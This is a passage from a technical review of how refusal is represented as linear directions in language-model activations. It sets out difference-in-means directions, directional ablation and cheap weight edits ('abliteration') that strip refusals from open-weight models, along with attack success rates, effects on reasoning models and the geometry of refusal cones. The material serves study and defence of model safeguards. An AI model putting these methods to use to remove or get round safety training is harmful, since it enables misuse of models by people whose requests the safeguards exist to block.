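# Attacks on the Linear Directions Behind Refusal in Language Models, and Defences Against Them

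## How refusal appears in a model's activations, and who can attack it

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, usually with a short apology. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training so that it answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. In each, they found one direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, or activations, whose removal largely stopped the model refusing. Later researchers dispute that there is only one such direction.

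Can anyone guarantee that a safeguard that depends on one linear direction will hold against attack? What does a developer gain from latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations?

Both questions matter most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training fixes) anyone can download, run and alter. People reach a closed model only through its developer's interface. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer can see who uses the model there and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall a published weight file, which is partly why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share. Developers also place filters around a model to screen requests and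 answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. The remaining safeguards are those that training has put into the weights, and refusal is a large part of these.

Safeguards on open-weight models have not held up well. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, places them four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks and says their safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the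 later GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. (They published through Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker.) Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

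A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

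Both steps in a layer add their output to a running vector instead of overwriting it. Each token has its own vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An *activation* is the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

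Two properties of the residual stream matter for attacks. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a signal that appears halfway through the model can still affect the answer at the end. Second, no single entry of the vector is special. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. A concept therefore need not correspond to any one entry, so researchers look for directions instead.

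### Concepts as directions

That search is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the concept more or less present. The hypothesis is appealing largely because of an older observation about word vectors, that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The architecture also gives reason to expect something like this, because much of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps plus constants, which can use a straight direction with little distortion.

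*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent *some* this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

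The weak version is more likely to be true but harder to test, because finding one concept that isn't linear doesn't rule out the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations scored 62 to 75% at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece. They scored 99% at predicting whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", so the information was linear, but researchers had first looked for the wrong feature.

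A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might track whether the model judges the request harmful or whether it is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that these are two distinct directions. Pushing activations along the *harmfulness direction* made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the *refusal direction* tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

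### Computing a direction and a projection

The usual recipe for the refusal direction is a subtraction. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, run the model on each, and record the activation $\mathbf{a}(x)$ for every prompt $x$ at one fixed layer and token position. The *difference-in-means* vector is the average over the harmful prompts minus the average over the harmless ones:

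$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{a}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

Dividing by its length gives a unit vector, $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$, which is the direction proper. The *projection* of a prompt's activation on that direction is a single number,

$$p(x) = \hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x),$$

and it indicates how strongly the associated concept is present.

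Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful prompts give the (invented) activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (4, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 onto this direction. The harmful mean projects to 7 and the harmless mean to 2, so the new prompt is slightly closer to the harmful group.

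The two harmless prompts project to 1.4 and 2.6 rather than 0, so an attacker who deletes the new prompt's entire component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ moves it below both of them. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this also happens in real models, because typical activations lie far from the origin and a behaviour is typically present to some degree. They instead measure from the mean activation on harmless examples. On that scale the average harmless prompt scores 0, the average harmful prompt scores 1, and the new prompt scores (4.8 − 2)/5 = 0.56. A linear function with a constant offset like this is called affine.

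The subtraction yields one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from 128 prompts of each kind, using the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible.

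### Three kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do with a direction depends on what they can touch.

A *weight-level attacker* has the model on their own machine and can change its weights, or its activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. They can also leave out the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, which sometimes include an instruction to be cautious.

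A *gradient-informed attacker* can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number affects some chosen quantity, but must submit ordinary text. This happens when a company serves an open-weight model through its own website. The attacker studies a private copy and then types the result into the public one. The restriction to text is a handicap because a gradient may point to a small shift in an embedding that no token in the vocabulary matches, so the attacker has to settle for the closest shift that real tokens can produce.

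A *text-only attacker* sees only the model's replies. Most users of closed models are in this position, but some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have undone safeguards that way as well.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Weight-level | Gradient-informed | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | The activation's component along a chosen direction, set to zero | Yes | No | No |
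| Fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | Yes | No | Only through a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Latent perturbation | Activations at an intermediate layer, by adding a vector | Yes | No | No |
| Embedding-space attack | The vectors fed to the first layer, which need not match any real token | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial suffix found with gradients | A string of real tokens after the request | Yes | Yes | Only by reusing a string found on another model |
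| Rewording, role play, repeated attempts | The wording of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every text corresponds to some sequence of embeddings, so a model that withstood every embedding-space attack would also withstand every text attack. A model that fails when an attacker optimises its embeddings freely might still withstand anything a person can type, because most sequences of embeddings correspond to no text. Much of the disagreement about defences arises because defenders have different attackers in mind.

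### How researchers judge whether an attack worked

Studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judges differ a good deal between studies.

The refusal detector that needs the least compute searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any match as a refusal. This works quite well because refusals are formulaic. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 refusals collected from the model Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the researchers could tell from the first token alone whether the model was leaning towards refusal.

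A reply without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful. It may be gibberish, off topic, or too vague to help anybody. When Marshall and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it answered a request for attack software with a string of digits and word fragments. A search for refusal phrases counts that reply as a successful attack.

Other researchers therefore have a second model read the reply. Arditi and colleagues paired the phrase search with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels each reply safe or unsafe. Marshall and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B only whether the reply was a refusal, which is closer to what the phrase search measures. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 5 for harm and separately from 0 to 5 for coherence, which distinguishes fluent harmful advice from alarming nonsense.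 With graded scores, though, researchers have to choose the score at which an attack counts as successful, and the success rate depends on that choice.

Success rates also depend on how replies are sampled. Arditi and colleagues always took the model's most likely continuation, which makes results repeatable. An attacker can draw many replies and keep the most harmful, as AISI's testers did in effect with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For these reasons, two success rates are comparable only if the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts are the same.

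### What each kind of study can show

Experiments that remove or add a direction give causal evidence. If removing a direction stops refusals, the model was using something along it. These experiments need a control, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steering Llama-3.1-8B along its harm direction at first flipped 23% of the model's judgements. When the researchers repeated the test with a random direction as a control and pushes of equal size, the harm direction flipped none, and they withdrew the causal claim for that model. Even a result that passes this control doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say theirs could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

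Measurements, such as training a classifier on activations or comparing the angles between directions, give weaker evidence about cause, because they show that information is present in the activations but not that the model acts on it. They can, however, help determine whether an attack that makes a model comply has erased the model's recognition of harm or only broken the link between that recognition and the response. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates look identical in the two cases, although they need different remedies. A broken link needs to be repaired, while erased recognition calls for more or better safety data.

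A successful optimisation attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves only that this search, with this budget, did not find one. Ruling out every attack requires a proof. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a given decision, and it holds only up to that size and under its assumptions. For example, a bound on changes to an activation protects against text only if someone can also bound how far text can move that activation.

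Training experiments compare a model that received defensive training with one that did not, under the same attacks. They can show what the training changed and what side effects it had, such as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their usual weakness is that the defence's inventors also choose the attacks. Retests address this with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. A retest can sharply lower the estimate of a defence's robustness. If the defence withstands the retest, the original estimate stands until someone finds a better attack.

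## Experiments that remove or add a refusal direction

To test the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues deleted it from models that were about to refuse and added it to models that were not. They used 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Some had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers, so the results don't depend on one training method.

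The researchers picked one direction for each model by scoring every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out prompts. To save time, they measured only how likely the model was to begin a refusal, without generating full answers.

Arditi and colleagues excluded candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may correspond to a particular word, such as the "I" that opens many refusals. Deleting that direction would stop the model from outputting "I cannot" without affecting whatever led it to refuse. Because their procedure picks the candidate that works best, they present the result as an existence proof and don't claim to have found the best possible direction.

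### Deleting the direction and adding it

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation $\mathbf{a}$ its component along the unit refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

In the earlier two-number example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a new prompt had the activation (4, 3), with a projection of 4.8. Ablation subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) and leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose projection is 0. It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

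Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and for every token, so that no later layer could reintroduce it. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models gave answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

The opposite test used 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too when the full difference-in-means vector was added at a single layer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

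An attacker could subtract the difference-in-means vector instead of ablating the direction. This stopped refusals about as well as ablation but did more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, even those with little of the direction in them. In the two-number example, a harmless prompt at (1, 1) would move to (−2, −3), with a projection of −3.6, far from the model's normal activations. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage with cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On ordinary answers that Llama 3 8B had written itself, the loss was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

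### What the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The case for sufficiency is strong, because adding one vector makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Removing one component makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, so someone who can add or remove this direction can largely control whether the model refuses.

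It is harder to show that a direction is necessary for refusal. If deleting a direction everywhere in the model stops refusals, that doesn't prove that no other direction can produce them. It also doesn't show where the model decides to refuse, because the deletion blocks any process that passes through that direction, wherever the decision is made. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds more than one refusal direction, uses the same two interventions, but only to test whether a direction is relevant.

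If deleting the direction makes a model comply, an attacker doesn't need to know where else the model represents refusal. Those other representations matter more to a defender, who wants to know whether any would remain to build a defence on after the direction is removed.

### Why a change to the weights does the same thing

The ablation described so far happens while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that an attacker can get exactly the same result by editing the weights once. The residual stream is a running sum of the token's embedding and the output of every layer, so if none of these terms has a component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, neither does the sum. Each term comes out of a weight matrix, so removing $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from everything those matrices can output keeps the direction out of the residual stream.

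Anyone can copy the edited model and run it with standard software. Making the edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. Practitioners call such edits "abliteration".

### How system prompts changed the results

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with other attacks by running 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark on six models. HarmBench includes a classifier for judging whether an answer is harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column is for adversarial suffixes optimised separately for each request.

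| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | Suffix search, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested |

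On the two smaller Qwen models, one general edit worked as well as a separate search for each request. On Llama 2 7B, however, removing the direction produced harmful answers only 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt, compared with 79.9% without the prompt.

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. This difference in wording does not fully explain the gap in attack success. With Llama 2's prompt, attack success on the edited Qwen models fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, success on the edited 7B models averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts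 more closely than Qwen in general.

A Llama 2 model with its refusal direction deleted still withheld harmful answers most of the time when its system prompt told it to. This is early evidence that refusal does not depend only on that direction, because some other part of the model could act on the instructions. But a system prompt gives developers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can leave it out, so the relevant figures for such an attack are those measured without one.

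### What the edit does to other abilities

The edit matters partly because it does little damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 models before and after the edit on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and found an average loss of less than one percentage point. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on the arithmetic test GSM8K. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

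Every edited model scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version gave reasons why a government might keep quiet, such as fear of panic. The direction therefore seems to affect more than outright refusals, including how likely a model is to contradict the user.

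A model edited to stop refusing can still give useless answers to harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it described a mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients of a bath bomb, and suggested adding essential oils for fragrance.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

In the two-number example, ablation pushed the new prompt below the harmless group, whose average projection is 2. Marshall and colleagues correct for this by putting back the average harmless component. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ for the mean activation on harmless prompts and $\mathbf{r}$ for the full difference-in-means vector, their edit is

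$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_B)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the edited activation's projection onto the refusal direction. At $\alpha = 0$ the projection equals that of the average harmless prompt, and at $\alpha = 1$ that of the average harmful one. In the example, the new prompt's activation, (4, 3), becomes (2.32, 0.76) at $\alpha = 0$. Its projection is then 2, whereas removing the direction entirely would make it 0.

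Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten open models, changing the activations at one layer near the middle. In their examples from Llama 3 8B, the model answered both a harmless question about changing careers and a request for attack software at $\alpha = 0$, and refused both at $\alpha = 1$. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ alone gave less control, because the result still depended on how much refusal the prompt had already produced. The corrected edit worked best slightly outside the expected range, at $\alpha$ of about −0.5 and 1.5, perhaps because the direction was slightly wrong or because linear edits can't erase refusal completely.

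The correction mattered most for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Plain ablation had made this model produce gibberish, but it wrote fluent answers once the harmless component was put back. This result comes from only one model, which is unusual because it is a recurrent network. It reads text by updating a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found similar failures in ordinary transformers when they ablated the direction only at the last layer. After the edit, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B got stuck repeating itself on half of its prompts. They attribute both failures to a large component that last-layer activations share whatever the text is about. If the estimated refusal direction overlaps with this component, ablating that direction disturbs activations on harmless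 text and has less effect on the difference between harmful and harmless text.

When Dang and Ngo removed the overlap from the direction, attack success on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 10% to 57%, and the share of garbled answers from Gemma-2-9B fell from 50% to 1%. On models with a large overlap, the affine correction altered 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless answers than removing the overlap did. Dang and Ngo tested eight models but only at the last layer, which Arditi and colleagues had excluded, so their results don't contradict the original ones. But they show that a failed ablation is weak evidence of a robust model, since the attacker may have used a poor estimate of the direction.

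Two common safety classifiers, used as judges, scored garbled text in opposite directions, and this alone could produce an apparent effect of 46 percentage points.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Whether an ordinary chat model refuses or complies has to be settled by the first word of its reply, but in a reasoning model this can be settled anywhere in the chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models to find out where this happens.

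They first sampled several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and several answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain mostly agreed, while different chains for the same prompt could lead to different decisions, so the chain of thought partly determines the decision. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence sometimes determined the decision, and two openings with almost the same meaning could reliably lead to opposite decisions. In GPT-OSS-20B, which its developer trained to reason about safety policies, the decision formed more gradually.

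They then computed one refusal direction from the tokens just before the chain of thought and another from the chain itself. They tested the effect of removing each one on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. The scores below run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and specific answer.

| Model | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
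| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than it had in ordinary chat models. The 24 prompts were hard cases. On a wider set of 487 prompts that included borderline requests, ablation reduced the refusal rate to about 10% or less in every model. GPT-OSS-20B had refused 93% of these prompts before ablation.

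The edit also damaged these models more than it did Arditi and colleagues' chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 prompts when the direction from the end of the prompt was removed, compared with 2% normally. Some ran in endless loops. In these models, refusal and general ability seem harder to separate along a single direction.

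Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, looked more closely at what the chain of thought contributes. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and pushed its activations away from refusal under different conditions:

| Activations pushed away from refusal? | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's original one | 0% |
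| Yes | The original one, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | A new one, written during the push | 94% |
| No | The one written during the push | 48% |

Removing the original chain of thought raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so that chain had been counteracting the change to the activations. With a compliant chain in its place, the model answered 48% of the requests even after the researchers stopped changing the activations. This is clear evidence that, at least in this one model, refusal depends partly on the text the model has written and not only on a direction.

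Yang and colleagues conclude that this makes reasoning models more robust to changes in their activations, but their 94% result suggests that the robustness would not hold against a realistic attacker. An attacker who controls the model has no reason to keep the chain of thought it wrote before the attack, and when the model could write a new one, the push worked about as well as it does in ordinary chat models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) likewise reports 91% attack success after removing one direction from Qwen3-14B.

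### Do newer models resist?

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, and developers may since have made refusal harder to remove. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same standard edit to 24 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They work for a security company that wants models without refusals for authorised hacking.

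The edit hardly changed Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, while Phi-4-mini and Llama Maverick lost refusals for every kind of harm. Model size did not predict the outcome, but architecture and type of safety training were better predictors. The edit covered at most 30% of each model's layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited every layer, so the two resistant models may only have needed edits to more layers.

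Hadetskyi and colleagues also computed a direction from cybersecurity prompts alone and removed it from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On their own test prompts, the model's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused every request for explicit content. The effect was much less specific to cybersecurity on prompts from public benchmarks, where cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51% and refusals in other categories fell by 6 to 24 points. A single direction shared equally by all refusals would not produce even this smaller difference between categories.

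*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) compared earlier and later releases in five pairs of models. The developer of a rival editing method had claimed that removing directions works on older models but increasingly fails on new ones. Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with the rival method, which adjusts the weights by optimisation without assuming that refusal lies along any direction. All the searches had the same nominal budget and the same limit on side effects.

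An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. Public benchmarks supplied 772 of them, and the other 200 were malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. Each figure in the table is the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Older → newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal | Same, public prompts | Same, malicious-code prompts | After the optimised edit |
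|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +11.0 | +9.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −6.8 | +49.3 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +45.2 | +4.8 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +20.2 | +5.9 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more. OLMo fits the developer's claim best. Its two releases refused almost equally often before editing, but the newer one kept 14 to 61 points more refusal afterwards, depending on the method. The optimised edit closed this gap, leaving both models refusing between 10 and 14% of requests.

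The other pairs are less clear. The newer Qwen and Mistral models already refused more than the older ones before the edits. Mistral's 18-point gap disappeared after the edit, so removal worked better on the newer model. The Gemma result depended on the prompts, with the newer model keeping more refusal than the older one on Young's malicious-code requests but less on the public ones. Gemma's overall increase also came largely from one failed edit, which left the newer model refusing slightly more than it had originally.

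Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. He accounted for this variation in two ways, and only the increase in the OLMo pair after direction-based removal stood out under both.

The cause is uncertain even there. Newer training may have spread refusal over more directions, but Young did not measure this. The OLMo and Gemma models also rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an edit to the weights can fail to remove part of the direction. When Young adjusted one method for this rescaling, its OLMo gap shrank only from 61 to 57 points. Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes.

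A high figure in this comparison doesn't mean that a model is safe, because it measures only how much refusal was left after a limited search. Young also tested edited models that members of the public had already released. One version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused only 0.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% for his own most successful edit, and its average score on ability tests was within a point of the original model's.

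## Measurements of how many directions refusal uses

Removing one direction stops most refusals in many models, but some refusals remain, and researchers disagree about why. Some conclude that a model represents refusal with several directions, or with a structure that no set of directions fully captures. Others find that one direction is enough to control whether a model refuses a harmful request.

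Much of the dispute comes from counting different things. A researcher can count the directions that carry information about refusal, or the directions an attacker has to change to control whether the model refuses. Many directions can carry the information even when changing one of them is enough to control refusal.

A *subspace* contains every sum of positive or negative multiples of a set of directions. Removing a subspace deletes an activation's components along all of its directions. A *cone* is like a subspace but allows no negative multiples. The *steering dimension* of a behaviour is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that reliably controls it, meaning that adding vectors from the subspace causes the behaviour and removing the subspace stops it.

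### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that refusal uses several directions. They searched for a direction by gradient descent rather than by subtracting means. They adjusted it until deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it barely changed the answers to harmless requests.

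In tests on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, deleting the optimised direction worked about as well as deleting the difference-in-means direction. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates were 80.3% and 79.7%, respectively. Deleting the optimised direction had smaller side effects, with 40% less accuracy lost on TruthfulQA on average.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole cones in which every direction controls refusal. An $N$-dimensional cone consists of the vectors

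$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and not all zero},$$

where the edges $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from inside it and ablated each one separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model. As they added dimensions, though, more of the sampled directions had low success rates, especially in the smaller models.

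An attacker needs to delete only one direction in a refusal cone to stop the refusal, not all of them together. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 6. A harmful prompt with activation (5, 4) has a sum of 9, so the model refuses it. Deleting the first entry leaves (0, 4), with a sum of 4, and deleting the second leaves (5, 0), with a sum of 5. Either deletion stops the refusal, and so does deleting any direction between the two axes, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. The cone includes only non-negative combinations of the two axes. This restriction matters because deleting the direction (0.71, −0.71) leaves (4.5, 4.5), which still has a sum of 9, so the model still refuses.

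Yet this model uses only the sum of the entries, which corresponds to the single direction (0.71, 0.71). Its cone exists because many directions overlap with that one. A cone therefore shows how many directions an attacker could choose from, each of which works alone, but it doesn't show that the model has several refusal mechanisms.

If a single direction controls refusal, that would also explain why cones get weaker as they get larger. The squared cosines between that direction and the edges of a cone add up to at most 1, so at least one edge of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of 0.45 or less with it.

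### Why orthogonal directions may not act independently

Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that orthogonality between directions doesn't prove that their mechanisms are separate. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are orthogonal, deleting $\mathbf{v}$ from an activation leaves the projection on $\mathbf{u}$ unchanged, but only at that layer. Later layers compute non-linear functions of the whole activation. If a later layer's output along $\mathbf{u}$ depends on the component along $\mathbf{v}$, deleting $\mathbf{v}$ changes the projection on $\mathbf{u}$ after that layer.

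They observed this in practice. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and followed both through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating one never changes how strongly the other appears. Write $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ for the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}$ for the activation when $\mathbf{v}$ has been ablated at every layer. The condition is that, for every layer $l$,

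$$\cos(\mathbf{a}^{(l)}, \mathbf{u}) = \cos(\mathbf{a}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}, \mathbf{u}) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{a}^{(l)}, \mathbf{v}) = \cos(\mathbf{a}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{u}}, \mathbf{v}).$$

In practice they penalised violations during the search, so the directions they found meet the condition only approximately. Several of these directions stopped refusals far more often than random directions did, although each new one was weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, attack success kept rising as they ablated more of these directions together, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

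This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are, because the gains add up. However, the combined test covers only one small model, and every search aimed at the same target answers. The researchers had generated those answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The result matters less to an attacker, since it took about four independent directions to beat one ordinary one.

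### Removing several directions at once

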